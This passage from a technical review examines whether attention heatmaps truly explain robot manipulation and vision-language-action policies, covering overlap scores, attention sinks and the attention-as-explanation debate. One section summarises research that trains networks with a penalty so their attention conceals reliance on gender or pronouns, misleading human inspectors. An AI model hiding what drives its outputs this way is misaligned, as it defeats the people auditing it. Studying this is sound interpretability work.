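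There is no comparable evidence for the key frames. The closest test used a network that received only the last frame of each stage, which should be enough if the policy needs little beyond the key frames. On new six-stage arrangements, this network succeeded in 42.6% of runs, compared with 50.6% for a network given the whole demonstration and 35.9% for one given only the demonstration's final frame. The frames from earlier stages therefore helped, but they didn't provide the full benefit of the whole demonstration. Duan and colleagues had expected the network with one frame per stage to do best. They suspect that randomly dropping time steps gave the whole-demonstration network more varied training data, which may explain the gap without any difference in what the network attends to.

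### Which execution to show

The heatmaps published by Duan and colleagues come from one execution. The paper has no score for how often the weights fall on the right block, and no experiment that changes a weight or moves an unattended block. A conference reviewer noted that the paper's account of the attention rested on "manual inspection", and asked how hard it was to find examples as intuitive as the one in the figure.

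That question matters because choosing which scenes to show can make a policy's attention look better than it is. Suppose the attention looks sensible in only 30% of scenes. Someone who checks ten independent scenes has a 97% chance of finding at least one good picture and a 62% chance of finding at least three, enough for a figure. Showing every head, as the appendix does, removes the choice between heads, but it doesn't show whether the execution was typical.

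Reinforcement learning, a related field where agents learn from rewards, has the same problem. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed work in that field in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and found 46 claims about agents that relied on heatmaps of some kind. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and none of the nine that relied on attention maps did.

Atrey and colleagues also showed that a convincing heatmap can mislead. In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a heatmap highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to support the popular idea that the agent had learned to aim at such gaps. When the researchers mirrored the bricks, moving the gap to the other side, the highlight did not move with it. Their heatmaps showed how changes to pixels affected the agent's output, not attention weights, but they were used to explain the agent's behavior in the same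 way.

They recommend that a claim state which objects are bright in the heatmap, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result. For the stacking policy, one might claim that high weight on block A means the policy has identified A as the next block to grasp, and will therefore follow A if A moves. One could test this claim by moving A.

### Attention points in camera images

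Robots rarely receive a list of block coordinates. An earlier design had already shown how a network could extract positions from a camera image in a similar way. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, used a layer called spatial softmax. The image-processing part of their network produces 32 maps, each of which responds to a different visual feature. If $z_{cij}$ is the response of map $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$, and $x_{ij}$ and $y_{ij}$ are that pixel's coordinates, then

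$$s_{cij}=\frac{e^{z_{cij}}}{\sum_{i'j'}e^{z_{ci'j'}}},\qquad (x_c,\,y_c)=\Big(\sum_{ij}s_{cij}\,x_{ij},\ \sum_{ij}s_{cij}\,y_{ij}\Big)$$

This is soft attention over pixels, where the values being averaged are the pixels' coordinates. Each map yields one feature point, and those 32 points are the only visual information the later layers receive.

Levine and colleagues trained a robot to hang up a coat hanger, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, hook a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. In their pictures, the points lie on the target object and the robot's arm. The final policy had more points on relevant objects and fewer on the background than a network trained only to locate the target. The paper shows this in example images but gives no count.

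The policy also learned from more than actions. Its image-processing layers first learned to predict the target's position from about 1,000 images, and its later training used actions from controllers that knew where the target was. The researchers used cloth to cover the robot's other arm, which held the target, so that the policy couldn't infer the target's position from the arm's appearance.

Further training on the actions helped. With the bottle, the final policy succeeded in 88.9% of trials at the training positions, against 55.6% for a policy that kept the features learned for locating the target. With clutter in the scene, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. These results fit the claim that training on actions produced better features for the task, though they don't show that the change in the points caused the improvement.

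A picture of points also doesn't show when attention is split between two objects, because the point can land on something between them, such as a mug. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes each feature appears exactly once in the image.

In *Spatial Attention Point Network for Deep-learning-based Robust Autonomous Robot Motion Generation* (2021), Ichiwara, Ito and colleagues taught a robot to pick up a yellow block, using attention points and four demonstrations at each of three positions. The robot succeeded in every trial at those positions and at two new ones between them. A recurrent network with an ordinary spatial softmax succeeded in 66.7% of trials at the taught positions and 25% at the new ones. In example frames, the attention points are on the robot's hand and the block, even when the block is in a new position.

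The motion-predicting part of this network gets all its visual information from the points, so their positions matter. But the network is also trained to predict the next camera image, which separately encourages the points to track whatever moves, including the hand and the block. Ichiwara and colleagues say the policy is robust because it ignores the background. In support of this, success stayed at 100% with darker lighting, a different table colour or extra objects on the table.

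*Deep Active Visual Attention for Real-time Robot Motion Generation* (Hiruma, Ito and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, gives a counterexample. A robot had to pick up a spray bottle, first dragging it closer with a tool if it was too far away. One comparison model, which resembled the 2021 design, correctly attended to the gripper, the tool and the bottle. But it succeeded in only 3 of 30 attempts to pick up a nearby bottle, because it tended to reach for the position that its motion-prediction component had predicted for the bottle. The network had memory and joint readings as well as attention points, so it could act on something else even when those points were correct.

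In the new model, the part that predicts motion also generates the attention queries, so the heads can change their targets during a task. The model picked up nearby bottles in 27 of 30 attempts. One of its four heads always followed the tool and another always followed the bottle. A third followed the gripper during picking and the tool during dragging, which Hiruma and colleagues interpret as attention to whatever is acting as the robot's hand. This head also shifted to unfamiliar tools when the robot used them, although they acknowledge that its first shift to one may have been accidental.

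Their account of the fourth head is weaker. The head followed the gripper during picking and the bottle during dragging, and they describe its role as "supportive data". Almost any attention pattern would fit that description, so it's hard to see what observation could count against it.

### Matching stages to demonstration frames

The other half of the 2017 idea, attention over the time steps of a demonstration, also had successors. In *Stage Conscious Attention Network (SCAN)*, Yeh, Chung and colleagues (2022) designed a policy to combine several demonstrations of different lengths. For each moment of the robot's own attempt, SCAN computes a separate set of weights over the frames of each demonstration. It then averages the results, so slow and fast demonstrations don't have to line up in time. The loss has no term that specifies where a stage begins.

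The paper includes attention maps for a two-stage task (pick up a cube and put it in a bowl) and a three-stage task (also push a cup off the table). In both maps, the weight falls mainly on frames near the start of the corresponding stage of the demonstration. Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the attention had learned to find stages.

The maps look less informative when compared with the success rates. Across 56 new environments, in the same setting as the maps, SCAN succeeded in 65% of attempts at the two-stage task but only 32% at the three-stage task. Both maps look orderly, so a reader couldn't tell from them that SCAN succeeds about twice as often on one task as on the other. The policy may attend to the right stage and still fail to carry it out. SCAN also uses a network that reads each demonstration forwards and backwards, so the vector for one frame can include information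 from any other.

Yeh and colleagues come closer to a test when they add demonstrations with needless movements. A comparison model that averages demonstrations moment by moment then no longer produces an orderly attention map, and its success rate drops sharply. SCAN's map stays orderly, and its success rate drops less. Attention and performance change together, which is better evidence than a single heatmap. But the result comes from one environment, with 20 runs per condition, and the extra movements could have harmed the map and the behaviour separately.

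### Heatmaps in 2025 and 2026

Recent policies give researchers many more maps to choose from. The policy in *VAT* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 56 action queries, one for each of seven values in each of the next eight actions, and every query attends to the image in every layer. The policy succeeded in 98.8% of episodes on LIBERO's Spatial suite, and the paper shows attention heatmaps from that suite. *VAT* also reports that versions using only very early layers still succeeded more than 85% of the time on LIBERO-10. A striking map from a late layer may therefore come from a part of the network that the policy could largely do without.

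A heatmap's appearance also depends on how its maker converts attention weights into colours. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) describes this process in unusual detail. It averages attention over heads, layers, 16 action queries and the ten steps in which the policy refines an action. It then subtracts the policy's average map over 100 reference frames, discards negative values, rescales and clips the rest, and raises the result to the power 0.6.

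These choices have large effects. Suppose one patch receives 5% of the attention in every frame, and another usually receives 0.1% but now receives 0.3%. The subtraction removes the first patch from the map and keeps the second, even though the first still receives over 16 times as much attention. The power then brightens faint regions, so a tenth of full intensity appears as a quarter. The resulting map helps show what has changed from one scene to another, but not where most of the attention goes.

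The main attention figure in *WorldGuide* colours only the top 3% to 10% of the attention mass, so at least 90% of the attention has no colour. *WorldGuide* says that the bright spot "consistently lands on the manipulated object" and that attention is not on the background. The figure cannot support the claim about the background, because the background could hold most of the attention and still look dark.

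*GazeAct* (2026) uses pictures to compare an ordinary policy with one that was also trained on where people look. It describes the ordinary policy's attention as "often diffuse", while the other policy's attention falls on the button of a rice cooker or a syringe in a tray. Comparing both policies on the same scenes is better than showing one policy alone, but whoever picks the scenes can still favour one of them. Claims that use words like "often" and "consistently" also need a count over many frames, such as the overlap scores that Shi and colleagues computed for OpenVLA and π0.5.

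## Measuring overlap between attention and labelled objects at each stage

Counting how often attention falls on an object requires labels showing which image patches belong to it. Shi and colleagues took these labels from the LIBERO simulator and used three scores to compare them with attention maps from OpenVLA and π0.5.

Let $A_j$ be the attention on patch $j$, and let $M$ be the set of patches that the labels assign to the object. Attention mass is the share of all attention that falls on those patches:

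$$\mathrm{Mass}(M)=\frac{\sum_{j\in M}A_j}{\sum_j A_j}$$

The second score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the labelled patches and the tenth of patches with the most attention, $H_{90}$. It divides the number of patches that are in both sets by the number that are in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{90}(M)=\frac{|H_{90}\cap M|}{|H_{90}\cup M|}$$

The peak-hit rate depends only on the single patch with the most attention. A frame scores 1 if that patch is in $M$ and 0 otherwise, and the rate is the average over frames:

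$$\mathrm{Hit}(M)=\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j A_j\in M\big]$$

### Perfect maps and random maps

In an image of 256 patches, the top tenth by attention contains 26. If block A covers 10 patches, even a map that ranks all 10 highest has an IoU of only 10/26, or about 0.38, because the other 16 patches in the top tenth are outside A. A random map would have about one of A's patches in its top tenth (26 × 10/256) and an IoU of about 0.03. Uniform attention would give A a mass of 10/256, or about 0.04, and a random peak would fall on A with the same probability.

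These reference points change with the size of the labelled region:

| Labelled patches (of 256) | Best possible IoU | IoU of a random map | Chance mass and peak-hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 26 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 128 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Raw scores can therefore make the overlap look weaker or stronger than it is. For a 10-patch object, an IoU of 0.14 is over four times the chance level and more than a third of the maximum, even though it looks low. An attention mass of 0.6 is barely above chance if the labels cover half the image.

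The scores can also conflict for the same map. If each of A's patches received just 1% more attention than the rest, the IoU could reach its maximum of 0.38 while the mass stayed at about 0.04, and the map would look flat to the eye. Conversely, if A's ten patches each held 5% of the attention, A would have half of the total, but the frame would count as a miss if one background patch had 6%.

### OpenVLA and π0.5 on tasks with two subgoals

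Shi and colleagues ran both models on LIBERO-10, where most instructions have two parts, such as turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it. At each step, they took the attention from the action queries to the image patches and averaged it over the action positions. They don't specify how they combined layers and heads. They split each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) at its midpoint and treated the halves as the first and second subgoals.

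They labelled either the task's relevant objects alone or those objects together with the robot. Only the IoU is available for both kinds of label:

| Model | Part of rollout | Object IoU | Robot-plus-object IoU | Robot-plus-object mass | Robot-plus-object peak-hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | First half | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.544 | 0.920 |
| OpenVLA | Second half | 0.129 | 0.197 | 0.556 | 0.943 |
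| OpenVLA | Whole | 0.150 | 0.197 | 0.588 | 0.960 |
| π0.5 | First half | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.610 | 0.623 |
| π0.5 | Second half | 0.142 | 0.227 | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| π0.5 | Whole | 0.138 | 0.223 | 0.633 | 0.635 |

The two models have almost the same object IoU, about 0.15 for OpenVLA and 0.14 for π0.5, but very different peak-hit rates, 0.96 and 0.63. Shi and colleagues interpret this as π0.5 spreading its attention broadly and OpenVLA concentrating on a few patches. That may be right, but π0.5 would also have a low peak-hit rate if one background patch often drew slightly more attention than any patch on the robot or objects.

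An object IoU of 0.14 is hard to judge because the paper doesn't give a chance level or the typical size of the objects. If a single frame had this score and the objects covered 10 patches, between 4 and 5 of those patches would be in the top tenth by attention, compared with 1 by chance. If a stove and a pot together covered 40 patches, the same score would mean about 8 in the top tenth, compared with 4 by chance. The overlap would be more than four times chance in the first case and about twice chance in the second.

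### What the robot arm adds to the score

Including the robot in the labelled region raises the IoU for both models. Shi and colleagues conclude that attention goes to the wider area where robot and object interact, not only to the object. The scores don't establish this, because a larger region tends to have a higher IoU anyway.

For instance, if the objects covered 10 patches and the robot another 50, the whole-rollout scores of π0.5 would imply that the top tenth included between four and five object patches and about 11 robot patches. An object patch would be about twice as likely as a robot patch to be in the top tenth, even though adding the robot raised the IoU from 0.14 to 0.22.

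The peak-hit rates are even harder to interpret. OpenVLA's rate of 0.96 means that the patch with the most attention was nearly always on the robot or a relevant object. The rate would be just as high if that patch was usually on the robot's arm, which is large and in view for most of the task.

One remedy is to report the regions separately. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, keep four totals: the objects that the instruction names, the other object with the most attention, all remaining objects, and the gripper. For "put A on B", this would separate attention to A and B from attention to C, even if the gripper were hovering over C. They also split patches on an object's edge, so if A covers 30% of a patch, 30% of that patch's attention counts towards A. However, their maps weight attention by gradients, which estimate how strongly each patch affects the predicted action, so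 the totals don't measure attention alone.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for size by dividing an object's attention mass by its visible area. Otherwise, a large object, or one close to the camera, could rank first just because it covers more patches.

The size of the labelled region may also explain an oddity in Shi and colleagues' scores. OpenVLA's attention mass is 0.588 over whole rollouts, but 0.544 and 0.556 in the two halves. If all three figures came from the same frames with the same labels, the whole-rollout figure would lie between the other two. Perhaps the labels for whole rollouts included the objects of both subgoals and those for each half did not, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

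### Half a rollout is not a stage

Shi and colleagues describe the halves as an approximate but consistent stand-in for the two subgoals, but the approximation can be poor. If the robot turns on the stove in the first 30% of a rollout, then 40% of the "stove" half belongs to the pot subgoal. The approximation is worse for failed attempts, since a robot that never turns on the stove may never get to the pot. OpenVLA fails on about two fifths of its LIBERO-10 attempts.

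Even so, in the stove task, attention moves from the stove in the first half to the moka pot in the second. A fixed preference for either object can't produce this shift, so the shift is better evidence than any of the averages above that attention changes with the stage of the task.

But the gripper also moves from the stove to the pot, so a policy that always attended to whatever was near its gripper would show the same shift in attention without representing either object as the current goal. One could test this by checking whether attention reaches the pot before the gripper does. The stove also remains relevant in the second half, because the robot has to put the pot on it, so moving attention away from the stove isn't obviously correct.

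Park and colleagues divided their π0.5 rollouts by action, measuring attention to the object while the robot reached for it and attention to the destination while the robot placed it. In the block example, the label would change from A to B when the gripper closes on A. This is closer to the meaning of a stage, but the gripper's position could still explain the measured attention.

Timing within a stage can matter too. Darwish and colleagues use attention to decide when to stop a failing robot, and their system makes no decision in the first two seconds because attention starts out diffuse. A single early frame could therefore make a policy look worse than it is if its attention is well placed later.

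### Reports that attention is diffuse

Several other papers describe the attention of VLAs as diffuse or misplaced. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed comparison in *Don't Blind Your VLA*. They asked each model whether it could see a named object, such as a hamburger or a baguette, and mapped its attention in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with no robot training, the attention was on the object. In an OpenVLA fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, it was noisy and often fell on the background or on other objects. Kachaev and colleagues call this an attention sink, although that term doesn't usually refer to diffuse attention.

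They judged these maps by eye and gave no overlap scores. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of robot training, because OpenVLA was built from a different vision-language model, Prismatic. Some of the contrast may come from differences between Qwen2.5-VL and Prismatic that predate robot training.

Shi and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of the same models and describe the opposite change. In their example images, fine-tuning on a task moved the action queries' attention from diffuse or background regions to the places where the robot and objects interact. Both descriptions could be true, since one concerns answering a question about an object and the other concerns choosing an action. OpenVLA learns from robot demonstrations to output actions, so it could lose the ability to find a baguette when asked and still attend to the baguette when reaching for it. Shi and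 colleagues warn that tests based on questions can fail to distinguish a loss of visual grounding from an inability to answer in the expected format.

The objects may also have mattered. In a separate test of visual concepts, Kachaev and colleagues found that OpenVLA scored 32% on weather symbols, compared with 62% for Prismatic, while both scored 69% on colours. They suspect that OpenVLA had forgotten concepts missing from robot data. Attention to an unfamiliar object might be diffuse for the same reason. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, tested models on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

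Kachaev and colleagues then added a training term that kept OpenVLA's internal image features close to those of a separate vision model. The attention maps became sharper, and success rose in 12 of 13 test conditions. In the remaining condition, an object changes position partway through the task, and success was 20% with the extra term and 23% without it. One would expect attention to the object to help most in this condition, so the sharper maps may not explain the improvement in the others.

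Other papers include shorter reports of the same kind. *ReconVLA* (2025) cites dispersed attention as the reason for training a policy to reconstruct the region it has to manipulate. *GazeAct* bases its description of "diffuse" attention on maps conditioned on the instruction. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* includes a score, but the score compares the most attended patches with where people looked, not with object labels.

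These papers, like *Don't Blind Your VLA*, propose ways to improve a policy's attention or visual features, so a baseline with untidy attention helps their case. Papers that use attention as a tool have the opposite incentive. This is a good reason to prefer scores over descriptions, but the word "diffuse" needs a score of its own, because overlap with an object doesn't measure how concentrated a map is. *When and What to Prune?* (2026) uses a suitable one, which adds up the attention on the most attended fraction $\kappa$ of patches:

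$$S(\kappa)=\frac{\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Top}_{\kappa}}A_j}{\sum_j A_j}$$

A map with evenly spread attention gives $S(0.1)\approx 0.1$, and one with all its attention on a few patches gives 1. A policy that attends only to the wrong block has a high $S$ but no overlap with the right one. A nearly even map can have a good IoU despite its low $S$, so the object IoUs reported by Shi and colleagues could come from maps that look diffuse.

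Some policies probably have more diffuse attention than others. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compared two versions of the part of a policy that generates actions, one initialised from a vision-language model's weights and the other from random weights. In four example rollouts, the randomly initialised version spread its visual attention across the scene. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because OpenVLA appears on both sides of it.

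### Choosing a query, a layer and a head

*Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much attention depends on the query in OpenVLA on LIBERO. It compared the patches that received the most attention while the model processed the image and instruction with those that received the most while it generated the action. The first map covered the scene broadly, and the second was more local. The two sets of top patches overlapped by about 50% on average, but often by less than 30% in individual rollouts.

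The overlap expected by chance depends on how many patches are selected. Two random selections of half the patches would overlap by 50% on average, and two random selections of an eighth by 12.5%. The main analysis doesn't state how many patches counted as most attended, so it isn't clear how far above chance the reported overlap was.

The first map also mostly shows image patches attending to other patches, rather than the instruction's tokens attending to patches. It averages over all the image and text queries, and there are 256 patches per camera but only about 30 to 50 text tokens. Since OpenVLA's tokens attend only backward, patches early in the sequence can also receive attention from many more queries than later ones. This could lower the map's agreement with the action map for reasons unrelated to the task.

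The choice of query seems to matter in practice. Liu and colleagues sped up OpenVLA by discarding seven eighths of the image patches. With an existing method that chooses patches using only the first kind of attention, the model kept 63% of its normal success on LIBERO. With their own method, which also uses attention from recent actions, it kept 89%. Their method removes near-duplicate patches too, so the query may not explain the whole gap.

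Researchers disagree about which layers to use. Kachaev and colleagues chose layers 14 to 24 because attention there was strongest and most clearly related to the object in the question. *Look Before Acting* (2026) finds that shallow layers reliably locate the relevant region when the queries are actions, and averages attention across several of them to reduce noise. In π0.5, Park and colleagues found the most attention to the current object in layer 12, followed by layer 8. The layer numbers are hard to compare because the models differ in depth, but they suggest that a map from one arbitrary layer can miss a signal present in another.

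Heads differ even more. Park and colleagues scored every head in π0.5 separately and found that only a few put much attention on the object that mattered at that point in the task. They later used one of these heads to track targets. The ranking came from only four episodes, all from one suite. Scores were lower for the wrist camera, probably because the object is often outside its view while the hand is far away. In those frames, attention to the object must be zero whatever the policy has learned.

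Averaging attention across heads can hide a few heads that focus on the relevant object. If one of eight heads puts 80% of its weight on block A and the other seven each put 4% there, which is the chance level, block A gets only 13.5% of the weight in the averaged map. The useful head may also change during a task. In an assembly task, Zhuang and colleagues found that one head's attention became more diffuse during the final placement while another head became the main contributor.

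The choice of query is the most likely reason OpenVLA's attention looks good in one paper and poor in the other, since Liu and colleagues found differences between queries within the same model and on the same frames. But the two papers also differ in their layers, objects and methods of judging, and neither varied these one at a time. A single experiment would settle the matter by running one OpenVLA checkpoint on one set of frames and computing the overlap and concentration for both kinds of query in every layer and head.

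### Agreement with a labeller

A score above chance means that an attention map matches a person's labels better than a random map would. The simulator determines which pixels show the stove, but a person decides whether the stove counts as relevant in the second half of the task and whether the robot arm belongs in the same region. Labelling only the moka pot would give the same map a different score.

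Overlap between attention and labelled objects also doesn't show that the policy uses what it attends to. Shi and colleagues found nearly equal object IoUs for OpenVLA and π0.5, but when they hid parts of the image, π0.5 was impaired most by hiding the target object and OpenVLA by hiding the whole robot.

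## Why a high attention weight need not mean high influence

A policy can put most of its attention on the right object even if that object barely affects its actions. An attention layer's output depends on more than the attention weights. Other parts of the network can also carry the same information around that layer, cancel it, or move it to a different patch.

### Weight times value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of an attention head as a sum with one term per item:

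$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that query $i$ gives to item $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the item's value vector in the form that the next layer receives. The size of the item's contribution is the length of their product, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$, but a heatmap shows only $\alpha_{ij}$.

Suppose that a head divides its weight among three patches while the arm reaches for block A:

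| Patch | Weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Block A | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Block B | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

The bare table has the largest weight but makes the smallest contribution. Blocking attention to it would still change the output because the weights must sum to one. A and B would absorb the freed 0.60, and their contributions would grow to 2.5 and 0.75. The table patch supplies almost no content, but its weight limits how much the head takes from the two blocks.

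Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a language model. For the separator token that marks the end of a passage, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for all other words. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by only about 22% around their average. A weight ten times larger therefore usually means a larger contribution, and the serious errors from treating weight as influence involve a few special items.

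The contributions of different heads can also cancel or duplicate each other. If two heads each put 0.8 of their weight on A, but one shifts the predicted hand position 5 cm to the left and the other 5 cm to the right, the averaged map shows strong attention to A and the total effect is zero. If both heads encode that A is on the left, and later layers need that information from only one of them, switching off either head alone changes nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier reports that removing some heads leaves a transformer's performance unchanged or even improves it.

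### Residual routes and mixed patches

Residual connections let what a position already contains continue through the network without any attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of each position's new vector came from other positions. If $c_i$ is the part from other positions and $p_i$ the part from position $i$ itself, the mixing ratio is

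$$r_i=\frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\|+\|p_i\|}$$

The average ratio in BERT was 97.1% when calculated from attention weights alone. It fell to 18.8% when the calculation also included the value vectors, the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows.

BERT may be an extreme case, because most words in the test texts were not masked, and Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that BERT mainly reproduces such words. An action query in a robot policy has to get its information from elsewhere, so it is more like BERT's masked positions, which took in relatively large amounts of context in the middle and later layers.

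A low ratio in each layer can still add up to heavy mixing. If a patch kept 81% of its content in every layer and these shares multiplied, only 8% of its content would be its own after 12 layers. This calculation is crude because the ratio compares vector lengths and ignores the feed-forward layers. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite evidence that one can often still identify the original word from BERT's later vectors. Still, mixing across layers makes a patch's place in the image an unreliable guide to what its vector contains. For example, a bright patch of table beside A may be supplying A's position, while a bright patch on A may be supplying information about the gripper.

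### Attention sinks and registers

Because softmax weights sum to one, a head can't put zero weight on everything. But it can keep its output close to zero by putting its weight on an item with a short value vector, which then acts as an attention sink. Earlier researchers had suggested that BERT's heads use the separator token this way when the input lacks the information they usually attend to. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this, as does an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators barely affects BERT's predictions.

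Vision transformers have a related problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that several large image models turned a small share of patches, mostly in uninformative background, into vectors with unusually large norms. These vectors held less information about their own location than ordinary patches did, and more about the whole image. The team concluded that the models were using these patches as storage. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. In models trained with registers, the abnormal patches disappeared and the attention maps became smoother.

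A heatmap therefore can't show whether a bright background patch contributes much. The patch contributes little if its value vector is short, but it may contribute a great deal if it stores information about the whole image, possibly including the position of block A.

VLAs seem to have attention sinks too. In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for sinks by their extreme internal activations, then shift attention away from them.

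### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a high attention weight means high influence. Most of the early experiments used text classifiers with a single attention layer. In these classifiers, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, attention averages those vectors, and a final layer classifies the result.

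Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word, where 1 is perfect agreement. On posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were around 0.1.

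They then kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched deliberately for alternatives and found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, for example, most of the attention moved from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Patient records that indicated diabetes were an exception, because a few words usually indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

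In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested classifiers that attend to whole sentences. They erased either the most-attended sentence or a random one by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the rest. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the classification. This is weaker evidence against attention as a measure of influence than it seems, because other sentences can reveal the same topic as the erased one.

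Redundant evidence is a less likely explanation for the result of their second test. They erased items one at a time until the classification changed, starting with either the largest attention weights or the largest gradients. Redundant evidence should increase the number of erasures needed in both orders. Yet for every model with an encoder (a component that mixes information between words before attention), the gradient order needed fewer erasures in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

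Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that a single network could produce them all. A binary classifier also reduces a review of about 179 words to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

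The first experiment tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. Making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. On tasks like the news one, the weights could explain little.

Next they imposed the original classifier's weights on a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the imposed ones. The weights evidently contained information about which words matter that was useful even to a different network. This is stronger evidence that the highly weighted words are relevant to the task than that they influenced the original classifier.

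Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a single network to imitate the original network's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This was harder than choosing weights separately for each text, but on film reviews the new network scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with substantially different attention. When they imposed its weights on the simpler network, the score dropped to 0.700. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that these results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what actually produced the output.

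Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to hide what they used. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{j\in I}\alpha_j\Big)$$

where $I$ is the set of words that should appear unimportant and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One classifier had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. The penalty cut the attention on gendered words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A version trained without those words reached only 93.3%. Three people looked at the highlighted words in 50 biographies. With the original attention, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions, and with the manipulated attention, none.

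The networks did this through the mechanisms described above. In a task where pronouns determined the answer, the recurrent network spread the pronouns' information to neighbouring words before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero, the network still classified over 99% of texts correctly. A network without a recurrent encoder made the pronouns' vectors longer instead. It kept nearly perfect accuracy with less than 4% of its attention on pronouns, and setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to chance, about 50%.

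Nobody trains robot policies with such a penalty, so these experiments show that misleading weights are possible, not that they are common. But action-only training doesn't rule them out, because a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1 produces the same contribution, and so the same loss, as a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4.

### The dispute since 2020

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to find out which inputs mattered when other methods exist for that purpose. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side and described the main positions as largely empirical. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention. They argue that the formal arguments against it are wrong and that "efficient attention", the part of the attention matrix that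 affects the output, has a causal role in language tasks that depend on context. Their defense applies to this corrected version of the weights, so it gives little support to an ordinary heatmap.

Work from 2026 mostly makes narrower claims. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that a token can receive high attention without being important to the predicted class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses attention maps, on the grounds that attention is part of how the network routes information. Both positions are reasonable, since the information that attention routes can be unimportant to the prediction.

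### Which arguments apply to robot policies

Finding alternative weights that give the same action proves little about a robot policy. With 256 patches, one head's weights can vary in 255 independent directions, because they must sum to one. If the action consists of seven numbers, small enough changes in at least 248 of those directions leave it unchanged. Almost any policy would therefore fail if the test were only whether other weights could have produced the same action in one scene. Wiegreffe and Pinter's stricter version, in which one network has to work on every example, is more informative. In the earlier example with three blocks on a line, several sets of weights gave the right answer for a single layout, but only one set did so for both layouts.

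The erasure results apply more directly to imitation-learning policies. An overhead camera and a wrist camera can both show block A, just as two sentences can both reveal that a question is about sport. Blocking the patch with the highest attention weight may then have little effect even though the policy was using it. Mixing also occurs in these policies, because the image encoders of OpenVLA and π0.5 are transformers that combine information across patches before the language model receives it.

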